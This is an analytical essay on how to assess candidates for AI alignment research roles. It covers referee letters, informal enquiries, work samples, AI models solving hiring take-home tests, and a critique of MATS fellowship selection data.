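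Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed 280 students who entered a biomedical PhD programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Referees had rated each applicant on a five-point scale. The ratings were significantly better for students who went on to publish at least three first-author papers than for those who published none. Grades, test scores, months of earlier research experience and interview ratings didn't distinguish the productive students from the others.

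This is encouraging for references, but the programme could only follow people it had admitted. It cut about 1,300 applicants to 300 before the interviews, partly on grades, test scores and letters, so the people it followed probably varied less on all three, which makes it harder to see what those measures predict. This range restriction is a weaker explanation for the interview results, because roughly three-quarters of those interviewed got an offer. Each interviewee had about five half-hour conversations with different professors. Graduate admissions interviews are often unstructured, and these may have been too.

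### Kind referees with different standards

The average rating in Hall and colleagues' study fell between "Exceptional" and "Outstanding", the top two points on the scale. These were students at a selective programme, but referees also have little reason to be harsh. They face no penalty for praising someone and rarely hear whether the praise was accurate. Someone who can't honestly write a strong letter may decline to write one, in which case the assessor never learns of their reservations.

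Readers don't always correct for this leniency. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* cites research in which candidates with inflated letters were more likely to get the job even when evaluators knew about the inflation. But in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme and found that applicants whose letters had more positive words were less likely to be admitted to a top-ten programme, other things being equal. The researchers suggest that committees discount flattery. Perhaps referees also use general praise when they have few achievements to describe.

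A candidate's choice of referees adds to the inflation. Suppose a candidate has 24 co-authors whose ratings of the candidate follow a bell curve around a fair rating, with a standard deviation of one point. If the candidate knows all the ratings and names the three most favourable co-authors as referees, their average rating will be about 1.6 points too high. With only five co-authors, it would be about 0.6 points too high. Real candidates know less about their colleagues' opinions, but someone from a large team may still have more flattering referees to choose from. An assessor can avoid part of the problem by picking one of the referees from the paper's author list.

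Referees also mean different things by the same rating. If one gives most people nine out of ten and another gives most people six, an eight from the second is stronger praise than a nine from the first. Bai, Esche and colleagues found that referees chosen by the same applicant often gave very different ratings. When a referee had written for several applicants, comparing each rating with that referee's average improved predictions of who would get in. Together, the ratings and letters also predicted who would become an assistant professor at a top-ten department five or six years later, even after accounting for the rank of the PhD programme. Only 52 of the 2,456 people followed that far got such jobs, so this result depends on few successes.

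The economics study describes referees who write often as more discriminating. They use more of the scale, give lower ratings on average, and their ratings rise more steeply with applicants' test scores. But test scores explain only about 4% of the variation in ratings, for frequent and one-time referees alike. Using the whole scale makes a referee's ratings easier to interpret but doesn't prove that they are right.

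MATS asks fellowship applicants for two referees' contact details at the start, but contacts the referees only for select candidates who reach a later stage. It sends them a form with its own questions instead of requesting a letter. A form makes answers easier to compare and takes less of the referee's time, and *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports limited evidence that standardised letters reduce differences in admission rates between social groups. Finding out how much the answers help MATS choose fellows would require the fellowship's own records.

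One grantmaker in the field says some applications fail because the project would be good only if done exceptionally well, and the applicant has neither a record in the area nor a referee whom the grantmaker trusts to be calibrated. A calibrated referee's confidence matches how often they are right. That's a sensible requirement for a difficult project, but it shuts out people whose colleagues the grantmaker doesn't know. The same grantmaker sets a lower bar for capable people from other fields who want to try alignment research, and also considers their earlier work, their proposal and a conversation with them.

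Assessors could keep records to find out which referees are calibrated. A fellowship that gets references from the same 40 researchers every year could note what each one predicted and how the fellow did. After a few years it would know which referees to believe when they call someone "exceptional", though it would learn nothing about the applicants it turned down.

### Asking around in a small field

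Many assessors also ask people the candidate didn't name. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed relied heavily on endorsements from colleagues they trusted, and the field is small enough that there is usually someone to ask who knows someone who worked on the paper.

There is a good case for informal enquiries. They can reach the engineer who shared a desk with the candidate, whereas the official referee may be a famous last author who met the candidate twice a month. For a middle author, they may be the only way to reach anyone who saw the work. The candidate can't limit them to admirers. The assessor may also know from experience how generous the person is with praise, and can ask a follow-up question if an answer sounds vague.

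But relying on referees the assessor knows favours the well connected. In the economics study, applicants with three referees who had written at least twice had more than four times the odds of applicants with none of getting into a top-ten programme, after accounting for test scores, ratings and attendance at an elite college. Bai, Esche and colleagues can't tell how much of this gap reflects better applicants and how much the referees' standing, since the frequent referees were also better known. In alignment, an assessor who phones friends will learn about people who have worked near those friends, but not about an equally good researcher in another country.

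People also repeat informal opinions they have heard from others. Suppose three people tell an assessor that a candidate is excellent, two points above average. If abilities and errors of judgement both have a variance of 1 and the three opinions are independent, the best estimate is 1.5 points above average. If two of the three are repeating what the other one told them, the best estimate is only 1 point above average. Bad opinions spread in the same way, and the candidate may never learn of them. Someone who quarrelled with one influential colleague could lose several jobs because assessors mistake that colleague's opinion for a consensus.

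Informal enquiries seem worthwhile for finalists but much harder to defend for drawing up a shortlist. The assessor should tell candidates before making any calls, because a surprise call may reveal to a current employer that someone is looking to leave. The assessor should make the same number of calls about each finalist, as far as possible, and ask the same questions each time. The questions should include "Did you see this yourself?", and second-hand opinions shouldn't count. If a call turns up something damaging, the candidate should have a chance to answer it.

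### Questions for a middle author's referee

Suppose the candidate is fourteenth of 25 authors on a paper about testing models for deception, and the contribution statement says only that they and five others "built and ran the evaluations". The assessor could ask a referee these questions:

| Question | What the paper leaves uncertain |
|---|---|
| When did you work with the candidate, and what did you see them do yourself? | Whether the referee knows the work or only shares a byline with the candidate |
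| Who were the other five, and what did each of them do? | How six people divided the work |
| Which choice in the evaluations was the candidate's, and what did others want to do? | Whether the candidate used judgement or followed a plan |
| Who decided what the candidate worked on each week? | How much supervision they needed |
| What did they try that didn't work, and how did they decide to stop? | The failures that nobody published |
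| If they had left halfway through, who would have taken over, and what would have been late or worse? | How much they added to the team |
| How many people have you seen do similar work, and where would you rank this one? | The referee's standards |
| What help would they need in the job we're offering? | Whether they could do as well without that lab's tools and colleagues |
| Who on the team might give me a different answer? | What a referee of the candidate's choosing might leave out |

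A kind referee can use the question about help to mention a weakness without seeming disloyal. Some referees won't be able to describe the failures because they promised their employer confidentiality, so a short answer about failures shouldn't count against the candidate. An enthusiastic referee who can't describe anything the candidate did has supplied very little evidence.

If the managers in the word-search contests are any guide, a supervisor may sincerely overrate their own part in the project and so understate how much the candidate did alone. When the supervisor's account conflicts with the candidate's, the assessor should ask one of the other five people who worked on the evaluations.

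## Work samples and research trials

An assessor who doesn't want to rely on anyone's memory can give the candidate some research to do and grade the result. Psychologists call such a task a work sample if it resembles the job. The candidate usually does it alone, and the assessor can ask to see the experiments that failed. Most of the evidence on work samples comes from ordinary jobs, and the best estimate of how well work samples predict performance has fallen by more than a third since the 1980s.

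### Why the estimates fell

*Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) puts the average validity of work samples at 0.54. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, about 34 of the 50 best performers would then be in the top 50 by work-sample score. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated that a work sample and a test of general mental ability together had a validity of 0.63, one of the three best combinations they found.

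The data behind these figures were poor. According to Sackett and colleagues, the 1998 summary relied on a 1974 narrative review for its work-sample data. Roth and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, found that this review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of its results came from comparing only the top and bottom thirds of workers, which exaggerates a correlation. In others, the people who rated job performance had also run the test or knew the scores. Roth and colleagues found six results with this last flaw, with an average correlation of 0.69.

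Without the flawed studies, the average correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after adjusting for unreliable measures of job performance. With a correlation of 0.33, about 30 of the 50 best performers would score in the top 50.

Sackett and colleagues adopted the 0.33 for work samples unchanged. Because of their argument about range restriction, they mainly lowered the estimates for other measures, such as ability tests, which fell from 0.51 to 0.31. They had no range-restriction correction to undo for work samples, because 53 of the 54 studies had tested existing employees and Roth and colleagues hadn't applied one. Work samples therefore still predict performance about as well as ability tests, but they now rank behind structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job-specific knowledge (0.40).

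*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that studies of existing employees can suffer from range restriction too, and that a lack of good data on it is no reason to assume there was none. It cites older reviews in which studies of applicants and of employees gave similar correlations. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) also disputes the advice against correcting. The objection could apply to work samples. If an employer had already chosen its staff with a structured interview that measured the same skills, a work-sample test studied on those staff would look less useful than it is.

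If earlier selection had cut the spread of work-sample scores by a tenth, the true validity would be about 0.36. If employers had in effect hired the top half on the same test, it would be about 0.50. Sackett and colleagues are probably right that selection this strong is rare in ordinary jobs, since they found no two types of selection measure that correlated much above 0.5. It may be more common in alignment, where candidates often have to pass one research task before they attempt another.

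Work samples overlap with other measures. Roth and colleagues found that adding a work sample to an ability test raised the correlation with performance by only 0.06. No comparable figure is available for adding a work sample to a structured interview, but if the two correlated at 0.3, together they would correlate with performance at about 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the interview alone.

None of this research tested alignment researchers. Roth and colleagues found no clear trend in validity as jobs became more complex, on a scale from unskilled work to science. That is mildly reassuring, but tasks differ so much in quality that the average is a poor guide to any particular one. The 0.69 is also a reason for caution about fellowships, where a mentor may admit people based on a task and later rate their research. Like the raters who knew the scores, the mentor knows how each person did on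 the task, so a strong correlation between task performance and research ratings could partly reflect the mentor's first impression.

### Twelve hours alone, then two weeks in a pair

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how the internal workings of AI models produce their behaviour. He also mentors fellows at MATS. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes his comment that his stream relies heavily on a work task to select fellows and has no interviews.

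For the round that closed in August 2025, applicants chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability and spent about 12 hours on it, up to a maximum of 20. They could study the field for as long as they liked beforehand and take up to two extra hours to write an executive summary. Nanda provided a long list of suggested problems and examples of successful past write-ups. He looked for technical skill, clear writing, a good choice of problem and scepticism about the results, and his ideal application would teach him something new. Applicants could submit existing work instead, but he held it to a higher standard.

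About 32 people were to join a paid five-week online phase. The first three weeks were part-time preparation, including short projects with other candidates, and the last two were a full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight people would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers in pairs, with Nanda checking in on each pair for an hour and a half a week. He chose those eight largely on the results of the sprint. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same numbers for the next round. MATS reports that a research sprint already informed admission to his stream in the winter of 2023–24.

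The 12-hour task shows how an applicant chooses a problem and decides what to try next, which a middle author's papers almost never reveal. An applicant who takes a problem from the list shows less about choosing one, but still has to decide what to do with it. The write-up contains only the applicant's own experiments, done without a frontier lab's private tools. If the task were only as good as the average work sample, it would remove about 11% of the uncertainty about how someone will perform. In the signal model, a paper with 25 equal authors removes 0.15% of the uncertainty about each one's ability. The first figure is about performance and the second is about ability, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters.

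The three weeks of preparation show whether someone can learn without much direction. Nanda describes the phase as unstructured, with only him for more than 30 candidates. A funder considering a solo grant would want to know how someone copes with those conditions, which a paper from a well-managed team can't show.

The sprint is long enough for an idea to fail and for the researchers to recover, and 12 hours may not be. But because researchers do the sprint in pairs, the attribution problem returns. By the earlier formula, the sprint removes only 17% of the uncertainty about each of two equal partners. If a mentor took the best quarter of candidates from solo sprints, their average ability would be about 0.9 standard deviations above that of the whole group, compared with only about 0.5 if the mentor took the best quarter of pairs. Some strong candidates would be rejected and some weak ones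 accepted because of their partners.

When candidates choose their own partners well, the result is more informative, but only about the pair. If partners' abilities correlated at 0.5, the sprint would remove about 32% of the uncertainty about each partner but still wouldn't show the mentor which one was stronger. Splitting the sprint into two one-week projects with different partners would help, though problems would have less time to emerge in each project. It would be easier to ask both partners separately who proposed each main experiment, and to compare the sprint with each person's solo application.

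Nanda has a good reason to assess applicants in pairs, because his fellows will work in pairs. He needs to know who makes a partner more productive, and a solo task can't show that. A funder choosing someone to work alone should put more weight on the first task than he does. Nanda calls his assessment of applicants very noisy, and his announcements don't contain enough data to check it against mentors' later ratings.

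### Coding tests, take-homes and trials

Most organisations can't offer every promising applicant five paid weeks, so they use shorter tests, at least in the early rounds. MATS started applicants for its January 2027 cohort with a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors could then add their own work tests. According to MATS, many technical streams have required coding tests such as CodeSignal's.

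A standard coding test is quick to mark and gives everyone the same problem, so it's useful for narrowing a long list of candidates. It can identify a good engineer who was easy to overlook in the middle of a byline. But someone else has already decided what to build and what counts as success, so a high score is very weak evidence of research taste.

A take-home task can include some of those decisions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, gives candidates a task lasting two to two and a half hours. Apollo's *We're hiring* describes the task as closely tied to real work and typically followed by three one-hour interviews. Apollo's job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* rules out general coding interviews in the style of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise puzzles. That seems sensible for a job designing evaluations, because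 practising puzzles can raise a score without making someone better at noticing that a model has misunderstood the question.

METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, lists an in-person work trial among its possible hiring stages, alongside a code screen and take-home tests. During a trial, an employer can see how someone responds when a colleague finds a flaw in their experiment, and whether they ask for help after an hour or three days. Hunter and Hunter estimated that, among the alternatives to ability tests for entry-level jobs in the US federal government, trying people out on the job would lose the least money. But those estimates come from a period when researchers often over-corrected for range restriction, and entry-level government work is very different from research.

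In a trial, unlike a written task, colleagues get to know the candidate and may grade the person instead of the work. An employer can reduce this bias by deciding beforehand what a good result would look like and having someone who never met the candidate grade the final write-up.

### When the model passes the test

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how Anthropic's models repeatedly spoiled one of the company's hiring tests. Hume is a lead on the team that speeds up the company's models on specialised chips. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates had taken the team's take-home test, in which they speed up a program on a simulated chip. The original version gave them four hours and let them use AI tools, as they would on the job.

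Hume avoided problems that depend on a single insight, and made the task deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish, so that scores would be well spread out. He says the test was predictive. The highest scorer in the first batch was soon working around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. These examples are encouraging, but they don't measure how well the test predicts job performance, because Anthropic can't see how the people it turned down would have done.

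By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the task from there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped at what looked like a hard limit on the simulated chip's memory. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way around the limit. By the end of two hours it had matched the best human score, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

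In the signal model, this kind of help reduces the candidate's weight. If an AI model does so much of the work that the weight falls from 1 to 0.2, and luck matters as much as before, a solo project removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about its author instead of half. The remaining signal may also reflect a different skill, such as noticing that the AI model has stopped too early. That skill is valuable, but an employer who still reads the score as coding ability will be misled.

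Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because staff use AI at work. Others suggested passing only people who did much better than Claude did alone. Hume worried that candidates spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so anyone trying to steer Claude would always be behind and might do best to just watch it work.

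He then tried a harder problem based on one of his own optimisations at work, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Engineers on many platforms have faced similar problems, so its training data probably included plenty of relevant examples. His next attempt was a set of puzzles with a tiny and very unusual instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform it. He deliberately left out debugging tools so that candidates have to judge whether it's worth building some or having a model build them.

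Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, though this doesn't show that they predict future work. He regrets losing the original test's realism. The team's job now consists largely of difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they work correctly, which are hard to test objectively in two hours. The new test is arguably no longer a work sample and may be closer to a test of general problem-solving. If so, the research on work samples is a poor guide to how well it predicts job performance.

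In January 2026, people still had an advantage when they had unlimited time. The fastest human solution to the original problem was much faster than anything Claude had produced, even after many hours of computing. Newer models may have closed the gap. Any organisation with a take-home test should run the best available model on it before each round of hiring and see where the result would rank. This includes anyone copying Nanda's 12-hour task, because a candidate may now be able to do with one good prompt what took skill in August 2025.

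### Forbidding help and encouraging it

Anthropic used to make applicants agree not to use AI assistants when applying. According to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*, the company wanted to judge their interest in the job and their unassisted communication skills. It relaxed the rule in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) now sets different rules for different hiring stages, and Hume's team makes its own exception. The table compares these rules with Nanda's.

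| Task | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: CV and application questions | Allowed for refining the applicant's own first draft |
| Anthropic: take-home tests in general | Forbidden unless the instructions allow it |
| Anthropic: performance-engineering take-home | Allowed |
| Anthropic: live interviews | Forbidden unless the interviewer allows it |
| Nanda: 12-hour research task | Strongly encouraged |

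Nanda wants to know how well applicants will do research with the tools they would normally use. He gave them a file of papers, tutorials and source code to load into a model. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. He recommended a model that was free at the time, which matters because an applicant who could pay for a better one might otherwise look like a better researcher.

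A test without AI can still be useful, because someone who can't explain why an experiment needs a control group will struggle to notice when a model leaves one out. But a ban on AI works much better in a live interview than at home. If a fifth of candidates ignore the ban on a take-home test and the model is better than most candidates, those who cheat will take a large share of the top places, and an employer that cares about safety will be rewarding people for breaking its rules.

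For research jobs, it is probably best to allow AI in the take-home and then discuss the result with the candidate live, without AI. The interviewer can ask which of the model's suggestions the candidate rejected, or how the conclusion would change if one assumption were different. A candidate who understood the work should be able to answer easily. Half an hour of questions would also catch most people who had paid a friend to do the task.

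### Who has the time

Long tests take up a lot of applicants' time. MATS accepts about 4 to 7% of its applicants, or one in 14 to 25. For its summer 2026 round, it shortened the general application so that most people could finish in one or two hours, which comes to 14 to 50 hours of applicants' time per place. At the same acceptance rate, a 12-hour task for everyone would take about 170 to 300 hours per place, nearly all of it from people who didn't get in.

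Nanda tries to make the task worthwhile for people he rejects. Applicants often learn a lot from it, and some unsuccessful ones have told him that it convinced them to pursue research. This benefits newcomers, but it is worth much less to an experienced researcher applying to six places. If an employer demands 12 unpaid hours, the candidates it loses may mostly be those with the best alternatives.

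People with full-time jobs or children will find it harder to take part. Someone with no other duties can fit twelve hours of work into a weekend, but a parent might need a month of evenings. Pay lets some people do Nanda's five-week phase who couldn't otherwise afford to, but it doesn't get them two weeks off work for the sprint, and he acknowledges that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the phase. Its events are optional, but most are between 5 and 8 p.m. British time, which is a bad time for anyone in Asia.

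Assessors can also mistake free time for ability. Many of Anthropic's candidates went past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying the problem. If assessors can't tell a 12-hour project from a 30-hour one, they will tend to choose the people with the most free time. They can enforce a short limit by having candidates start and finish within a window they choose themselves, but that's impractical for a task spread over several evenings.

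An organisation can reduce these burdens by starting with a test of an hour or two and saving the long task for people with a realistic chance. Tasks longer than about half a day should be paid. Accepting earlier independent work in place of the task would help people who have already shown what they can do. Nanda's higher standard for such work seems fair, since applicants may have had months to improve it, but a parent with one good project shouldn't have to produce another to prove they can work quickly.

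Even a demanding work test is short compared with a research project. Nanda describes research taste as slow to learn because the feedback is poor, and a researcher may need months to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. In a 12-hour test, the sensible choice is a small question that will probably have an answer. Someone who does this well shows good judgement about scope, but not whether they would abandon a failing project after four months or persist with a good one that looked hopeless. Even a sprint lasts only two weeks. Work samples are therefore better for finding people who can carry out an existing agenda than people who can start a new one. For a post that depends on long-term judgement, a six-month contract with a proper review at the end would be a better test than a harder take-home.

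## What the records of one alignment fellowship show

A programme that tests its applicants and later rates those it admits can check whether the tests predicted the ratings. The most detailed such check in alignment research is probably *MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026), a set of 31 short analyses of admissions to the MATS fellowship. It has no named author, isn't on MATS's website, and hasn't been peer reviewed. Its notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI model probably did much of the work.

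MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed the analysis publicly, and its application page for the January 2027 cohort doesn't mention it. But the analysis fits what MATS has published. The *Summer 2026* page gives the same cohort size, 120 fellows with 100 mentors, and the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes similar graded research plans. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment written on MATS's behalf, says mentors' ratings of fellows have consistently risen, whereas in the analysis they are flat over four recent cohorts. Both could be true, because the comment goes back to 2022.

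The commentary in the analysis sometimes contradicts its own tables. For example, *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* describes scores on a policy writing test as "visibly higher" for the applicants whom mentors wanted, but both groups average 3.2 in its table. The tables are safer to rely on, so the figures below come from them unless otherwise stated.

### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

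The summer 2026 cohort, MATS's tenth, was the first with a central review of all applications. About 2,200 people described their backgrounds and chose tracks such as empirical research or policy, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest. For empirical research, the composite score was 50% research skill, 35% technical skill and 15% soft skills. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose these weights by judgement and didn't fit them to data. MATS also cut the research score by 40% if the person's experience was in a distant field. On a four-point scale, that would lower an outstanding physicist's composite score by 0.8 points. The average composite score for empirical applicants in the final stage was about 2.5.

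The remaining candidates applied to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The streams ranked the candidates they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people.

The analysis uses two main outcomes. The first is whether an applicant was ranked, which in *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* means that at least one stream put them on its list. Ranking shows whom mentors wanted before seeing them work in the programme, and a test can predict it simply because the mentors looked at the test. The second is the ratings that mentors gave their fellows during the programme. Ratings are better evidence of research ability, but they exist only for people MATS admitted, and the tenth cohort had none yet.

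*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 for how well the composite score predicts which of the 1,683 empirical applicants were ranked. The AUC is this high largely because the composite helped decide who reached the mentors, and the 892 people who didn't reach them had almost no chance of being ranked. If MATS had passed on exactly the 791 highest scorers, and the mentors had then picked 147 of them at random, the AUC would still have been 0.79. Among the 791 who did reach the mentors, the AUC was 0.68, which is better evidence that mentors valued qualities similar to those the composite measures.

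The streams didn't agree much on whom to prefer. According to *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's own ranking and the composite ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. Most of this spread could be chance, because 21 of the 25 streams ranked ten people or fewer. But interpretability streams do seem to give more weight to mathematics and research skill, and streams that study how to control untrusted models seem to give more to software and soft skills. A rejection by one stream is therefore weak evidence of how well someone would suit another.

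### The coding test and the mentors' ratings

MATS used the same CodeSignal coding test for its seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and then with mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with overall rating | With "research execution" | With "mission alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
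| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

High scorers on the test were clearly more likely to get in, though this may be partly because suspected cheats were given a score of zero. Among those admitted, high scorers did no better than other fellows. The analysis gives no margins of error for its correlations, but when we pool the three cohorts, the average correlation between test score and overall rating is about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.06. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

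The evidence doesn't justify dropping coding skill as a criterion. Suppose 400 people apply to a programme. Half are strong coders, half are strong researchers, and the two skills are unrelated, so there are 100 people with each combination. The programme admits everyone who is strong in at least one. Of the 200 strong coders it admits, half are strong researchers. But all 100 of the weak coders it admits are strong researchers, because it rejected the applicants who were weak at both. Because of this effect, called collider bias, anyone who studied only the fellows would conclude that strong coders tend to be worse researchers, even though the two skills were unrelated among the applicants.

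Selecting people by their scores can also make a useful test look useless. Suppose a coding score and a review of past research each correlate at 0.3 with later performance, but not with each other, and the programme admits the top 10% on the sum of the two. Among the people admitted, the coding score's correlation with performance falls to about 0.07. If the review's correlation is 0.5 instead, and the programme still weights the two equally, the coding score's correlation falls to about −0.05, even though the coding test helped the programme choose among all the applicants.

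If a programme in this model weighted its evidence perfectly, the correlation among its fellows would be small but positive. The slightly negative average at MATS is therefore a mild sign that MATS gave coding scores too much weight.

The last column of the table fits this explanation. Coding scores had almost no relation to how well fellows carried out research, but a clearly negative one to how committed their mentors thought they were to the fellowship's mission. This is what we'd expect if MATS admitted some people mainly because they could code and others mainly because they cared about safety. (Strong coders may also just care less, and records of admitted fellows can't separate the two explanations.)

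In its tenth cohort, MATS let 14 people into the final stage because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Five of them (36%) got ranked, compared with 19% of all the empirical applicants at that stage. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with the 14 regular applicants with the lowest composite scores, none of whom got ranked, and concludes that the coding route "added clear value". That comparison is unfair because those 14 applicants averaged a composite score of 0.06, while the coders averaged 2.55. With so few people, 36% isn't reliably different from 19% either, and a ranking doesn't measure research.

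Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the streams and gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task, which 87 people completed. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that scores on this task correlated at 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the composite. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but range restriction probably lowered both, so the result is inconclusive.

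MATS's continued use of a coding test seems reasonable if the test is a minimum standard for jobs that involve a lot of code. Using it to choose between two fellows who both passed would be a mistake.

### What an application predicts

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines everything reviewers had recorded about an applicant, including education, experience, the coding score and, for the later cohorts, human reviewers' scores. It reports how much of the variation in ratings this combination accounts for (R²). The text gives R² as under 25% in every cohort, but the table lists 34% for one cohort and 26% for another.

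Those figures are too high in any case, because the analysis fitted its model to the same few people it then tested the model on. With enough features and few enough fellows, even meaningless features will seem to predict something. The description suggests that the model had five features for the seventh cohort and nine for the later ones. On that assumption, a standard correction gives these results:

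| Cohort | Fellows | Reported R² | R² expected from meaningless features | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | About 0 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

After correction, "under 25%" is about right. The exact numbers are still not very reliable, partly because the summary page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, gives different numbers of fellows for two of the three cohorts.

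Most of the useful information seems to come from human judgement of past work. For the ninth cohort, central reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* finds that these four scores alone had an R² of 0.16 in the eighth cohort and 0.18 in the ninth. After the same correction, both fall to about 0.12, a correlation of 0.35. That is about as predictive as the average work-sample test in ordinary jobs, and it covers only people who had already been admitted.

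The same report tested a language model that sorted the skills on each CV into "Familiar", "Applied" and "Expert". The number of skills in each group had an R² of about 0.05, barely higher than meaningless features would have. This was a simplified version of the scoring that MATS used for its tenth cohort, so the full version may do better. Until someone compares it with mentors' ratings, there's no evidence that it predicts research as well as the human reviewers did.

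### Where the referees work

Applicants to the tenth cohort could list up to two referees, and a language model sorted the referees by employer. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of those who didn't. This is a comparison of finished applications with ones that MATS rejected early or that people abandoned, some of which had no referees. Among the empirical applicants who reached the final stage, having such a referee predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.57.

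*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* repeats the comparison with mentors' ratings in the ninth cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Adding the referee's employer to a model that already included the central reviewers' scores did not improve the model's fit (the R² stayed at 0.183), probably because the reviewers had already noticed who was active in the field.

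The commentary omits a larger difference in the other direction. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, and those without one averaged 7.67, even though in the tenth cohort applicants with such referees were more likely to be ranked. With eight types of referee and fewer than 90 fellows, one gap of this size could easily be chance. It could also be collider bias again, if MATS accepted some people for their academic background despite weaker evidence elsewhere.

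These comparisons use only the kind of organisation each referee works for, not what the referee wrote. If both referees work for the same kind, a detailed account from someone who watched the applicant debug an experiment counts the same as two polite sentences from a colleague. MATS presumably has the completed reference forms, and comparing their contents with later ratings would be much more useful than comparing employers.

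### Research taste and publications

Some streams in the tenth cohort also asked applicants to take a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took the test.

| Result | People | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
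| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

The AUC for ranking was 0.63, about the same as the composite's among the same people and roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.3. The test scores were almost unrelated to the composite, so the test seems to measure something the application doesn't. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that adding the first part of the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.68, though the margin of error just includes no improvement.

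This result is not very encouraging, because ranking is not what an assessor cares about. The people flagged for misusing AI scored as well on average as the top group but rarely got ranked, which suggests that mentors saw the test results and acted on them. If so, the test and the rankings agree partly because mentors followed the test. The coding test also looked good at this stage, and only later ratings raised doubts about it. Nobody knows yet whether the research-taste test will do better, but mentors' ratings of the tenth cohort should provide the first evidence.

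According to the overview, the reviewers' score for publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application features predicted whether fellows would later publish, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, and publication record contributed most in the two cohorts that had reviewers' scores. These figures are also too optimistic. One cohort had only 21 fellows with complete records, and a model with up to nine features could seem to sort them fairly well by luck. It's also unsurprising that people who have published tend to publish again, since they may prefer projects that end in papers or already know how to finish one. The outcome measure also doesn't distinguish minor papers from important ones.

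This is weaker support for judging a middle author than it may seem, because the reviewers scored the publication record as a whole, and the analysis doesn't separate papers an applicant led from papers on which they were one of many authors.

### One impression, four ratings

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. This corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the ratings. If they were unrelated, the factor would account for about 25% of the variation.

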